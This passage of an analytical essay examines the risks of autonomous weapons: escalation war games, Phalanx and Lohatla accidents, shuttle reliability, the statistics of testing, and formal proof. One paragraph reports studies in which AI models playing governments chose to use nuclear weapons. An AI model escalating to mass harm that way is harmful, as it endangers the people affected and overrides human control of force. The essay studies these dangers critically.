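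An article from NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, distinguishes two ways autonomous weapons could cause a crisis. Escalation is accidental if it results from something nobody intended, such as a malfunction, and inadvertent if someone acts deliberately without realising that the other side will see the action as a serious escalation. The escalation by the boats in the strait is inadvertent, because they do what their owners programmed them to do.

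*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the research organisation RAND, describes a war game that tried out the idea. Players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future East Asia where both sides used many autonomous systems. RAND reported that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation, and that players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their weapons.

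Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020) published an account of the moves. China, on the advice of its AI, blockaded a single Japanese port with one destroyer, which baffled the Americans. China later sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China then fired missiles at their fleets.

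In this account, speed matters less than RAND's summary suggests. The Americans misunderstood the blockade, and China may have thought it could destroy uncrewed craft without much risk because nobody was on board. People seem to have decided to sink the submarine after deliberation. RAND concluded that the risk was lowest when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and highest when it was the other way round. That is plausible, but it comes from one exploratory game, and other players might have chosen differently.

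The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a more controlled test in 2023. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security managed a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. CSIS randomly split them into two groups with the same briefing, except that only one group learned how much AI the rival was using. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, including diplomatic, economic and military measures. The groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference.

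CSIS concluded that AI is not inherently escalatory and complained that nobody had properly tested warnings of "flash wars". But its own game could not test them either, because the rival's moves were fixed in advance, which ruled out a feedback loop, and people rather than machines chose the responses. The sample was also so small that, if the groups were about equal in size, the proportions choosing a given response had to differ by around 50 percentage points for the game to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Some players did worry that the rival's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack.

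More recently, researchers have had AI models play the governments. Kenneth Payne found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of his simulations. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models avoided war in the first two versions but used nuclear weapons in the third, which gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledged that they could not explain why their results differed from Payne's. If the goal was responsible, the result resembles the crash, where a program told to sell and given no minimum price kept selling. These models were making decisions for whole governments, so the results are weak evidence of how weapons would react to each other in seconds.

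### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet officer had more time to check a machine's warning. An automated system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. He was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

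Petrov considered what an American attack would probably look like, which the warning system did not take into account. Programmers could add a rule to distrust reports of very small attacks, but only if they thought of it beforehand. An enemy who learned of the rule could also begin with a very small attack. Petrov's judgement was also risky, because if the missiles had been real, he would have used up some of the few minutes his superiors had to respond.

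It is uncertain how much his decision changed, since he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might also have recognised the error. One success can't show how often officers in his position would get it right. But he had minutes to think, even with nuclear missiles supposedly on the way, whereas the wildest phase of E-mini trading was over in seconds.

### No one to stop the trading

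After 2010, the SEC and the exchanges extended trading halts to individual shares whose prices move too sharply. Scharre reports that these halts happen a few times on an average day, and that more than 1,000 happened on one day in August 2015. The halts have limited the damage from sudden falls, but the falls still happen. They also could not save the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost almost $10 million a minute for 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software fault.

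Scharre's main reservation about his own analogy was that war has no referee who can stop both sides at once. In the crash, one computer could stop all E-mini trading because it took place on one exchange, but shares traded on many exchanges, and some kept falling after E-mini prices had begun to recover. Many firms also had programs that stopped trading when something looked wrong, and by stopping together they worsened the shortage of buyers. A military can program its own weapons to pause after a first exchange of fire, but the enemy's weapons may keep firing.

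After the crash, exchanges cancelled some of the most absurd trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Falling prices also attracted buyers, which helped the market correct itself. Deaths in a military clash, however, are more likely to bring retaliation.

Other differences make a clash between weapons slower to escalate than one between trading programs. Drones and missiles take minutes or hours to reach distant targets, and their supply is limited. Ten boats with eight missiles each can fire 80 times, while the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. A war between machines would therefore probably slow down before it spread across a continent, though 80 missiles might be enough to make two governments continue the war deliberately. The analogy works better for cyberattacks and electronic jamming, which, like trading, happen at machine speed and do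 not use up ammunition.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

If nobody can halt both sides, the two sides can still agree in advance how their machines should behave. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and near misses between their ships and aircraft. It required ships to keep clear of the other side's formations, forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships, and provided signals for announcing manoeuvres, but it did not limit the size of either navy. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss incidents. In 2021 Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

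The two navies in the strait could, for example, agree that their boats would always respond with less force than they faced. Both multipliers would then be below one, so their product would be too, and every incident would die down. Neither navy would have to reveal its exact multiplier or anything else about its software. The agreement could also set minimum distances and a signal showing that a boat had no crew. Such a signal might have helped in RAND's game, where players used autonomy settings to send messages that the other side could easily misread.

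Compliance would be hard to verify because a navy could change its software overnight, but rivals can see how a boat behaves without inspecting its code, and they could raise violations at regular meetings, as the Americans and Soviets did. A more serious problem is that rivals could exploit the rules. If a boat must turn away when another vessel comes within 500 metres, a rival that knows this can herd it out of the strait. In 1972 the negotiators could rely on captains to recognise such tricks and call each other on the radio. Autonomous boats would need a person ashore to do the same, and in wartime the enemy would probably jam that person's link to the boats. An incidents agreement would therefore be most useful during a crisis, before either side has decided to fight.

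## Ship and base defence guns: keeping a weapon within narrow limits

Since 1980, navies have had guns that can find a target and fire at it without a human order. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that have such a mode, in which a person can only stop the firing. These weapons are the strongest counterexample to his argument, because armed forces have had them for decades and nothing like the mass fratricide he feared has happened. Most of them have a much shorter range than Patriot, which also has an automatic mode.

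### How a Phalanx fires

The best-known of these weapons is the Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm gun that the US Navy and 15 other navies use against missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. The gun sits on a swivelling mount with its own radar and computer. In automatic mode it works like this:

1. A search antenna measures the distance, direction, height, speed and heading of objects around the ship.
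2. The computer discards anything that is moving away, could not turn sharply enough to hit the ship, or is flying too slowly or too fast. The crew can adjust the speed limits.
3. If an object passes these tests, the mount turns towards it. At about 8 km a second, more precise antenna starts to track it.
4. At about 2 km the gun opens fire, at up to 75 rounds a second. The radar follows the bullets as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim until they meet.

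The crew can also choose a mode in which the computer only recommends firing. Automatic mode exists because a missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the last 2 km in less than seven seconds.

A Phalanx needs little from the ship except electricity, cooling water and a compass heading, so it can keep working after the ship is damaged. It also doesn't use IFF, so a faulty data link like the one on the Gettysburg can't affect it, but it can't use a working link to identify friendly aircraft either.

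The land version is part of C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a system the US Army first sent to Iraq in 2005 to protect its bases. A network of radars detects and tracks incoming rounds, and software aims the gun. According to Scharre, a person has to approve each target, so C-RAM is semi-autonomous, although it is often cited as an autonomous weapon. Human approval can therefore sometimes fit into a very short engagement if the machine does everything else.

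### What each limit does

A Phalanx attacks only fast incoming objects. Very few harmless things fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile, so the gun avoids most of the problem of identification. It only has to measure speed and direction, which radars do well, while a drone that attacks tanks has to recognise them.

Short range and brief activation reduce the number of exposures. Suppose that friendly objects appear at a rate of ρ per square kilometre per hour, that the weapon covers a circle of radius R kilometres, that the crew leaves it in automatic mode for T hours, and that it wrongly attacks a fraction e of the friendly objects it meets. The expected number of wrong attacks is

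ρ × πR² × T × e

Because the radius is squared, a weapon that reaches 40 km has 400 times as many friendly objects within range as one that reaches 2 km. A crew that uses automatic mode for ten minutes a day instead of all day reduces T by a factor of 144. Limiting both range and time in this way cuts the expected number of wrong attacks by a factor of 57,600 without any improvement in the software.

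In practice the gain is smaller. Crews switch to automatic mode when they expect an attack, which is also when friendly missiles, decoys and aircraft are most likely to be in the air, so ρ and probably e are higher than usual. Rounds can also travel beyond the range limit, which applies only to targets. A Phalanx is effective to about 1.5 km, but its rounds can travel 5.5 km, far enough to hit a ship beyond the target. The C-RAM gun fires shells that destroy themselves if they miss, because they would otherwise land around the base.

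Keeping the gun switched off also carries a risk. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx was on standby because nobody expected an attack, and 37 sailors died. Any captain who remembers the Stark has a good reason to leave automatic mode on for longer than the time given by the formula.

Aircraft often fly over the bases that C-RAM protects, so its software draws a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. The operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the area is clear. Scharre praised these overlapping safeguards and noted that the Army designed C-RAM after the Patriot shootdowns. How much protection the operator's check adds depends on where the operator's information comes from. If a friendly aircraft is missing from the radar picture, the software will not draw a sector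 around it, and an operator relying on the same picture will not see it either.

Finally, the crew can reach the weapon. The guns with automatic modes that Scharre described were on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, where people controlled them by wire and could physically disable them. A remote supervisor relies on a radio link and software, and a single hack could both make the weapon attack the wrong targets and lock the supervisor out, whereas a crew with an off switch within reach could still stop it.

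A crew member who can switch off a Phalanx will not stop its first burst. If they need two seconds to react, the gun has already fired 150 rounds. Firing continuously, it would empty its 1,550-round magazine in 21 seconds, quite possibly before anyone reached the switch. The magazine's limited capacity may therefore protect friendly ships better than the crew does.

### Three Phalanx accidents

On 11 October 1989, USS El Paso was practising with its Phalanx gun against a target drone off Virginia. The gun hit the drone, then fired again as the wreck fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing its navigator and injuring a second sailor. The explanation is less certain than the casualties, because the Navy at first said only that unidentified objects from the gun had hit the two men.

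If the explanation is right, the gun did what its designers had built it to do. A falling drone can still be an incoming object, and the computer had no rule against firing towards a friendly ship. The failure was in the planning of the exercise, and what follows from shooting towards a ship is easy to foresee. In Perrow's terms this was a component-failure accident, with a procedure as the component. (Six years earlier, debris from a drone that a Phalanx had destroyed bounced off the sea and into USS Antrim, where it killed a civilian instructor.)

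An accident on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, is harder to classify. The battleship USS Missouri was shelling the Iraqi-held coast of Kuwait when an alarm warned of an incoming missile. The Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to draw the missile away. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. The Missouri was 2 or 3 miles away, on the other side of the chaff. Its executive officer estimated that four rounds had hit the ship, one of which went through a guest berth. Nobody was hurt.

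The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, which relies partly on that officer's recollection, places the incident during a real attack, when the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi missile. It says the Phalanx "malfunctioned" but doesn't explain how. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, places it during a second alarm that afternoon, after the Gloucester had left. In this version there was no missile. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, mistook the smoke for a missile launch.

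The second version looks very much like a normal accident. A burning oil well led to a false warning, the warning led one ship to release chaff as a decoy, and the chaff set off another ship's gun. Each defence made sense by itself, but together they put rounds into the ship they were protecting. There were only seconds to intervene. However, any designer of a naval gun knows that ships fire chaff, and should have tested the gun against it. Chaff also drifts slowly, and the gun, a Phalanx, is supposed to ignore slow objects, so it may simply have had a fault. No explanation of why it fired has been published, so the evidence only supports calling this probably a normal accident.

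The third accident happened on 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii. An American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri when the ship's Phalanx gun shot down the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected and survived. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021) reports that the accident was first attributed to a mechanical fault in the gun and later to human error. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the A-6 was still within the gun's range.

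This was a component-failure accident started by a person. How much blame the officer deserves depends on the length of the tow cable, which the two governments disputed. American officials said the target was 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would have passed the ship 23 seconds after the aircraft by the American figure, or about half a second after it by the Japanese one. No officer could have timed an order to within half a second, so if the Japanese figure is right, the people who planned the exercise made the more serious mistake.

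### The South African gun

The deadliest of the four accidents killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the South African army's training ground at Lohatla on 12 October 2007. It involved a different weapon, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun. People often cite the accident as an early case of a robot killing its operators.

*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, describes eight guns in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When it resumed firing, it swung left and fired along the row. All the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the barrels and clamps them in place. A computer sets the limits of movement only in the other, electric mode.

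The first press reports were much more dramatic. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a computerised gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Lekota said it fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) shortened the time to an eighth of a second, which cannot be right, because one barrel would then have fired faster than the six barrels of a Phalanx combined. A later report gave eight shells in two seconds.

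Suspicion soon fell on the software. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defence guns in the 1990s, told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen one go out of control several times in trials. The testers had strung a rope between steel poles to stop it swinging, and it knocked the poles down. He had also heard that the manufacturer had warned that the gun was unsuitable for fully automatic control. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quotes an analyst at Jane's, the defence publisher, who disagreed and said the accident was "not a robot gone out of control". He suggested that a shell had exploded in the breech, but investigators settled on a different cause.

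The army's board of inquiry found that a mechanical link to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin that had failed on the same kind of gun in another country. When the army inspected its 48 guns, ten had sheared pins. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) adds that both the board and the police ruled out software and human negligence as causes. By then, Young was arguing that the crew had not fitted the end-stops, metal blocks that prevent a gun from turning too far.

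On these findings, Lohatla was a component-failure accident. The broken component had nothing to do with autonomy, and the gun was not selecting targets. If the end-stops were missing, there were two failures, but it was still a component-failure accident, because end-stops are there to prevent a gun that breaks loose from hitting the people beside it. The finding that nobody was negligent is less convincing, since more than a fifth of the guns had sheared pins and routine maintenance had apparently not found them.

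There is good evidence on the casualties and fairly good evidence on the broken part, but poor evidence on why a clamped gun could swing at all. Lekota promised to publish the results, but in *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, a statement on Politicsweb, an opposition party was still asking his successor for the full report.

### Why a narrow envelope might defeat the theory

In Perrow's theory, normal accidents require complex interactions as well as tight coupling. A Phalanx in automatic mode is tightly coupled, because it is designed to fire at a missile as soon as it detects one. A defender of such weapons can reply that it is not complex, because it has few connections to the rest of the ship, it responds to a handful of measurements, and few kinds of object approach a ship at missile speed. On this view, engineers can list most of what could go wrong and test for it.

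The length of the list affects whether a navy can test every combination of conditions. Suppose that ten conditions might affect the gun, such as chaff in the air or a friendly ship behind the target, and that each is either present or absent. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and a navy could eventually test them all. With 30 conditions there are more than a billion, which is too many to test. A narrow operating envelope limits the number of conditions and so keeps the weapon in the upper left of Perrow's chart, where accidents come from parts and procedures that people can improve.

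If this is right, Scharre's conclusion does not follow from autonomy alone. A government could permit weapons that attack by themselves if it kept them within narrow limits, and several treaty proposals contain such limits. Scharre conceded much of this, since he thought the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons might be manageable if people used them only in limited, controlled settings.

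The accidents mostly support the defender's argument. Three of the four were component failures, and only one of those involved a gun that kept firing after it had hit its target. But the Jarrett's Phalanx fired at the chaff with nearly every limit in place. It was a short-range weapon used against incoming objects, on a crewed ship, during an alarm. The complexity came from outside the gun, because several ships with their own decoys and guns were defending themselves at once. Limits on one weapon do not cover what the weapons next to it will do, though in this case they did keep the accident small.

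### No rate per hour

It would be useful to know how often these weapons make mistakes per hour of automatic operation, but no navy appears to have published the number of hours. The list of accidents is probably incomplete too, because a burst that hits only water may never become public and some of the 30 or more countries are very secretive.

Even an exact number of hours would not let us estimate the accident rate precisely, because only one of the three Phalanx accidents, the Jarrett's, clearly occurred in automatic mode outside an exercise. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, one accident in H hours gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of about 0.025/H to 5.6/H. If H is between 10,000 and a million hours, which is only a guess, the true rate could be anything from one accident in 1,800 hours to one in 40 million.

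Hours of operation are also the wrong measure of safety, for the same reason that sorties were a poor one for Patriot. A gun that spends a thousand hours in automatic mode on an empty ocean has had no chance to hit a friendly ship or aircraft. The record does make many undisclosed disasters unlikely, since it would be hard to hide that a Phalanx had sunk a friendly ship. But it cannot show that the guns are safe in crowded skies, where navies may increasingly need them against cheap drones.

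### Where the limits stop working

Most of the limits depend on the weapon staying with its crew. A Harpy searches a wide area for hours, so it does not have the short range, the brief activation or the switch within the crew's reach. A Phalanx also travels, but its surroundings are much the same wherever the ship goes, mostly sea and sky. The surroundings of a weapon that roams over land vary far more, and the conditions that might affect it soon become too numerous to test.

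Targeting people is worse than targeting missiles. Speed and heading identify a missile, but a fighter and a farmer walk at the same pace, and no other measurement tells them apart. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey from a peace research institute in Stockholm, includes robotic sentry guns alongside the ship guns. A sentry gun is also a short-range defensive weapon in a fixed place, so it can satisfy the limits on range and place and still shoot a civilian who wanders up to a fence. There is also much less need for it to fire by itself because, as Scharre pointed out, attackers on foot are slow enough for a person to approve each shot.

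Vehicles are somewhere in between. It is easier to tell a tank on an empty battlefield from civilian traffic than to tell a fighter from a farmer, but many armed groups fight from ordinary pickup trucks. A rule that permits attacks on "military vehicles" is therefore much wider in a town than in a desert, even with the same software.

A weapon's limits can also widen while it stays in the same place. The Phalanx began as a defence against missiles and aircraft. In 1999 a new version added an infrared camera so the gun could also attack small boats and slow aircraft, and the US Navy has since fitted this version to all its ships that carry the gun. The camera also lets the crew look at a target before firing, which Newdick thinks helps prevent friendly fire. But small boats and slow aircraft include fishing boats and helicopters, so the old assumption that nothing innocent approaches like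 a missile does not cover them. The Army made a larger change of this kind when it adapted Safeguard's automatic mode for Patriot.

Each change may be reasonable, but the danger is that people keep trusting the weapon because of its safety record under the earlier limits. Years of safe operation against missiles are not evidence that a Phalanx would be safe in automatic mode in a strait full of fishing boats.

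## The space shuttle and what testing can prove

NASA's space shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Two of those flights, or about 1 in 68, killed everyone on board. *Challenger* broke up during launch in 1986, and *Columbia* broke up during its return in 2003. Yet the shuttle's flight software was among the most reliable ever written. It had more than 250,000 lines of code in 1986 and about 500,000 by later counts, and its programmers reduced its errors to nearly zero.

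The shuttle shows that engineers can make a large program almost free of errors, but that a machine controlled by such a program can still be dangerous. Almost error-free software is therefore not enough to show that good engineering will make autonomous weapons safe. Scharre accepted that testing would make accidents rarer, but thought it could never rule them out. Arithmetic partly determines how far testing can go and how anyone would know that it had gone far enough.

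### Good software in a dangerous machine

The physicist Richard Feynman highly praised the shuttle's software in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the report of the presidential commission on the *Challenger* accident. NASA's programmers checked each new line of code, then each module, then the whole system. A separate group then tried to find faults in the finished program, as a suspicious customer would. The group found an unexpected error only about six times in the history of the programme, and NASA studied how each one had arisen.

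Feynman found nothing like this care in the rest of the shuttle. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before *Challenger*'s last. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when the erosion was three times as deep, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

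One of those seals failed and destroyed *Challenger*. *Columbia* was lost because foam from the fuel tank broke a hole in its wing, and foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights too. Perfect code would not have saved either crew, so both accidents are good evidence against judging a system by its best part, though neither was a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

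Feynman also asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. The working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and the managers said 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Estimates for the main engines alone varied just as much. An independent engineer put the risk at 1 or 2 in 100, NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers again at 1 in 100,000. Estimates for the booster rockets could at least draw on past flights. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might reduce this to a little under 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that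 with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

The flights since then have supported the engineers. The chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights was 39 per cent if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. But the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*'s last flight, and that record was easily consistent with both estimates.

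### The 3/p rule

It is possible to work out how many successful flights the managers would have needed to support their figure. Let p be the probability that a single trial ends in failure, and suppose that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a system with a failure rate of p would manage it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

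(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

NASA's managers would have needed some 300,000 flights to demonstrate the loss rate they claimed, 1 in 100,000. Their 24 flights could rule out only a loss rate above about 12 per cent. A single failure during testing raises the total number of trials needed to about 4.7/p, where p is the failure rate the tester wants to demonstrate. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 47,000 trials.

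Patriot is a more relevant case. For friendly aircraft to make up only 1 per cent of its engagements in 2003, it would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties. Demonstrating that rate with real aircraft would have taken 1.35 million flights without an error, about 33 times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

By the same rule, it is much easier to show that a weapon is bad. If a drone misidentifies one vehicle in 50, a tester who shows it 150 vehicles has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. Feynman made the related point that a system with a substantial risk will usually have near failures before it kills anyone, as the shuttle's seals did, so engineers can learn more from studying these than from counting successes. This helps less with software, which may work perfectly until it receives the one input it handles wrongly.

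### Why more software does not solve the problem

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), is the standard work on the limits of software testing. They considered systems such as aircraft controls, which may need a probability of failure as low as 1 in a billion over a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

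They then looked at two ways around this. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extend the trend. In an experiment they cited, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 corrections. However, the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years.

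The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose there are three versions, each fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two fail together. If the failures are independent, this happens about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, that chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli cited an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than they would expect if the failures were independent. Giving the drones in a fleet different software may therefore protect the fleet less than its designers hope.

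Testers also cannot easily confirm that the versions are independent. If shared errors occur once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a century will probably find none.

All this applies to extremely low failure rates, and Butler and Finelli did not say that testing is useless for higher ones. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest" levels of reliability at most. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, was more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

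These views are compatible because the reliability a weapon needs depends on how many friendly or civilian objects it will encounter. A weapon that will encounter a million of them needs an error rate below one in a million to have a good chance of harming none. If it will encounter only 100 in its service life, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 leaves a 1 per cent chance of any wrong attack, and 30,000 trials are enough to demonstrate that error rate. A narrow operating envelope reduces these encounters, which makes a weapon easier to test as well as safer.

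### When the tests do not resemble the war

The 3/p rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of how people will use the system. For software, the rule's validity depends mainly on this assumption. Software does not wear out, as Butler and Finelli pointed out, and for any given input it is either right or wrong. Only the inputs the program receives vary by chance. A failure rate therefore describes a program in a particular environment, and it can change completely when the environment does.

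Imagine a drone that wrongly attacks 1 civilian vehicle in 100,000 in open country, where the backgrounds are simple, and 1 in 20 in towns. The army tests it on 30,000 civilian vehicles, but only three of them are in a town, because the test range is in a desert. The drone has a 64 per cent chance of passing without a mistake. If it does, the army can announce with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. If half of the civilian vehicles it meets in the war are in towns, the real rate will be 1 in 40.

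The statistics were correct for the test range. Scharre wrote that when people cannot supervise a machine, they have to be able to predict how it will behave where they use it, including when it will fail. A good average from somewhere else is not enough to predict that.

An enemy that knows about the towns can make this worse by fighting there. The enemy also has an easier task than the army, which wants to show that mistakes are rare everywhere. The enemy needs to find only one mistake that it can trigger at will, and it can search for one on a captured drone for as long as it likes. The army can search first by paying its own people to try to fool the drone. This is worth doing, but if they fail, a more inventive enemy may still succeed.

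### Simulation, trial use and monitoring

Simulation is the obvious way to run enough trials. If a simulated encounter takes a tenth of a second, 3 million of them take three and a half days. Live trials at one every ten minutes would take 57 years. Butler and Finelli allowed for such an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could demonstrate even the 1-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months. Butler and Finelli doubted that many real systems would qualify, partly because testers also have to work out whether each answer was right. Simulation makes this checking easier because the programmers know what they put in front of the weapon.

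However, any mistake in the simulator affects every run. Before 2003, engineers could have simulated millions of aircraft flying past Patriot batteries without producing a ghost track, unless they had thought to include interference between neighbouring radars. Perrow's theory concerns conditions that people have not thought of, and a large number of runs is excellent evidence only about the conditions they have.

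Trial use is better in this respect because the real world supplies the inputs. An army could connect a new targeting program to its radars but not to its launchers, and record what the program would have attacked while people made the actual decisions. If the program tracked a million friendly aircraft and never marked one for attack, and the observations were independent, its error rate in those conditions would be below about three in a million. The army would have learned this without endangering anyone. It could then let the program fire in the easiest conditions, with few weapons and under human supervision, and widen its use in stages.

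Staged trial use is probably the best answer to the objection that such weapons can't be tested, but it has two weaknesses. Strictly speaking, the count of successes restarts at zero whenever programmers change the software, and an army at war may change it every few weeks. Enemies may also save their best countermeasures until the weapon is allowed to fire.

Expanding a weapon's use in stages can also go wrong the way the shuttle's safety reviews did. Feynman found that officials often accepted a risk because earlier flights had survived it, and so their standards slowly loosened. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Monitoring protects against this only if someone investigates small anomalies and has the authority to suspend the weapon's use in the meantime.

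### What a proof covers

Formal proof avoids the 3/p rule. Engineers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do or never do, and then prove that the code satisfies it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The method is old, but it used to be too expensive for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify.

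AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this because a language model's fabrications do no harm here. If the model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic and a company called Theorem did the work in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

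The project started from small test programs that developers use to feed random data to their libraries. Software turned each test program into a theorem that the program would finish normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude then wrote the proofs, typically about 600,000 lines each. When it found a real bug, it corrected the library and proved the corrected version. It found hundreds of bugs, some of which appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

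Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years somewhat overstates the progress, because the seL4 proof showed that the code did everything its specification required, while most of Claude's theorems show little more than that a program will not crash. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) criticised the project on these grounds in *Pre-QED*. They built a small library that lets a program read a file in pieces. The library has a bug. It limits each read to the length of the whole file and ignores how much has already been read. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte file and then asks for 40 more, it gets 16 bytes from beyond the end. A typical test program reads only once, so a proof about that program is valid even though the library still has the bug.

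Lim and colleagues proposed proving theorems about every permitted sequence of calls to a library, and published the necessary test programs for 29 libraries. They acknowledged that these theorems will be harder to prove, but they think the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove.

For weapons, that difficulty is much greater. Suppose a drone must not fire outside a certain area. Engineers could prove that its software never fires when the navigation receiver reports a position outside the area, but an enemy may be feeding the receiver false signals, so they could not prove from the code that the drone itself never fires there. Similarly, even if engineers had proved in 2003 that Patriot's software classified objects exactly as its specification required, it would still have classified the Tornado as a missile.

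Even so, proof is a better reply to Perrow than testing is. His argument depends on interactions that nobody foresaw, and a proof covers every interaction inside the program, including the unforeseen ones. It can therefore remove one source of the complexity that makes normal accidents possible. It does not cover interactions with things outside the mathematical model, such as another ship's decoys, a faulty radio or an officer who misunderstands an order. Such interactions played a large part in the accidents with Patriot, Phalanx and the Gettysburg.

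### Testing an image classifier

Proof helps least with the software that picks out targets in a camera image. Nobody can write a specification of what a bus looks like in terms of pixel brightness, so engineers train a network on examples instead. They can prove that the code running the network will not crash and, for some networks, that slight changes to an image will not change the answer, but neither proof shows that the answer is correct.

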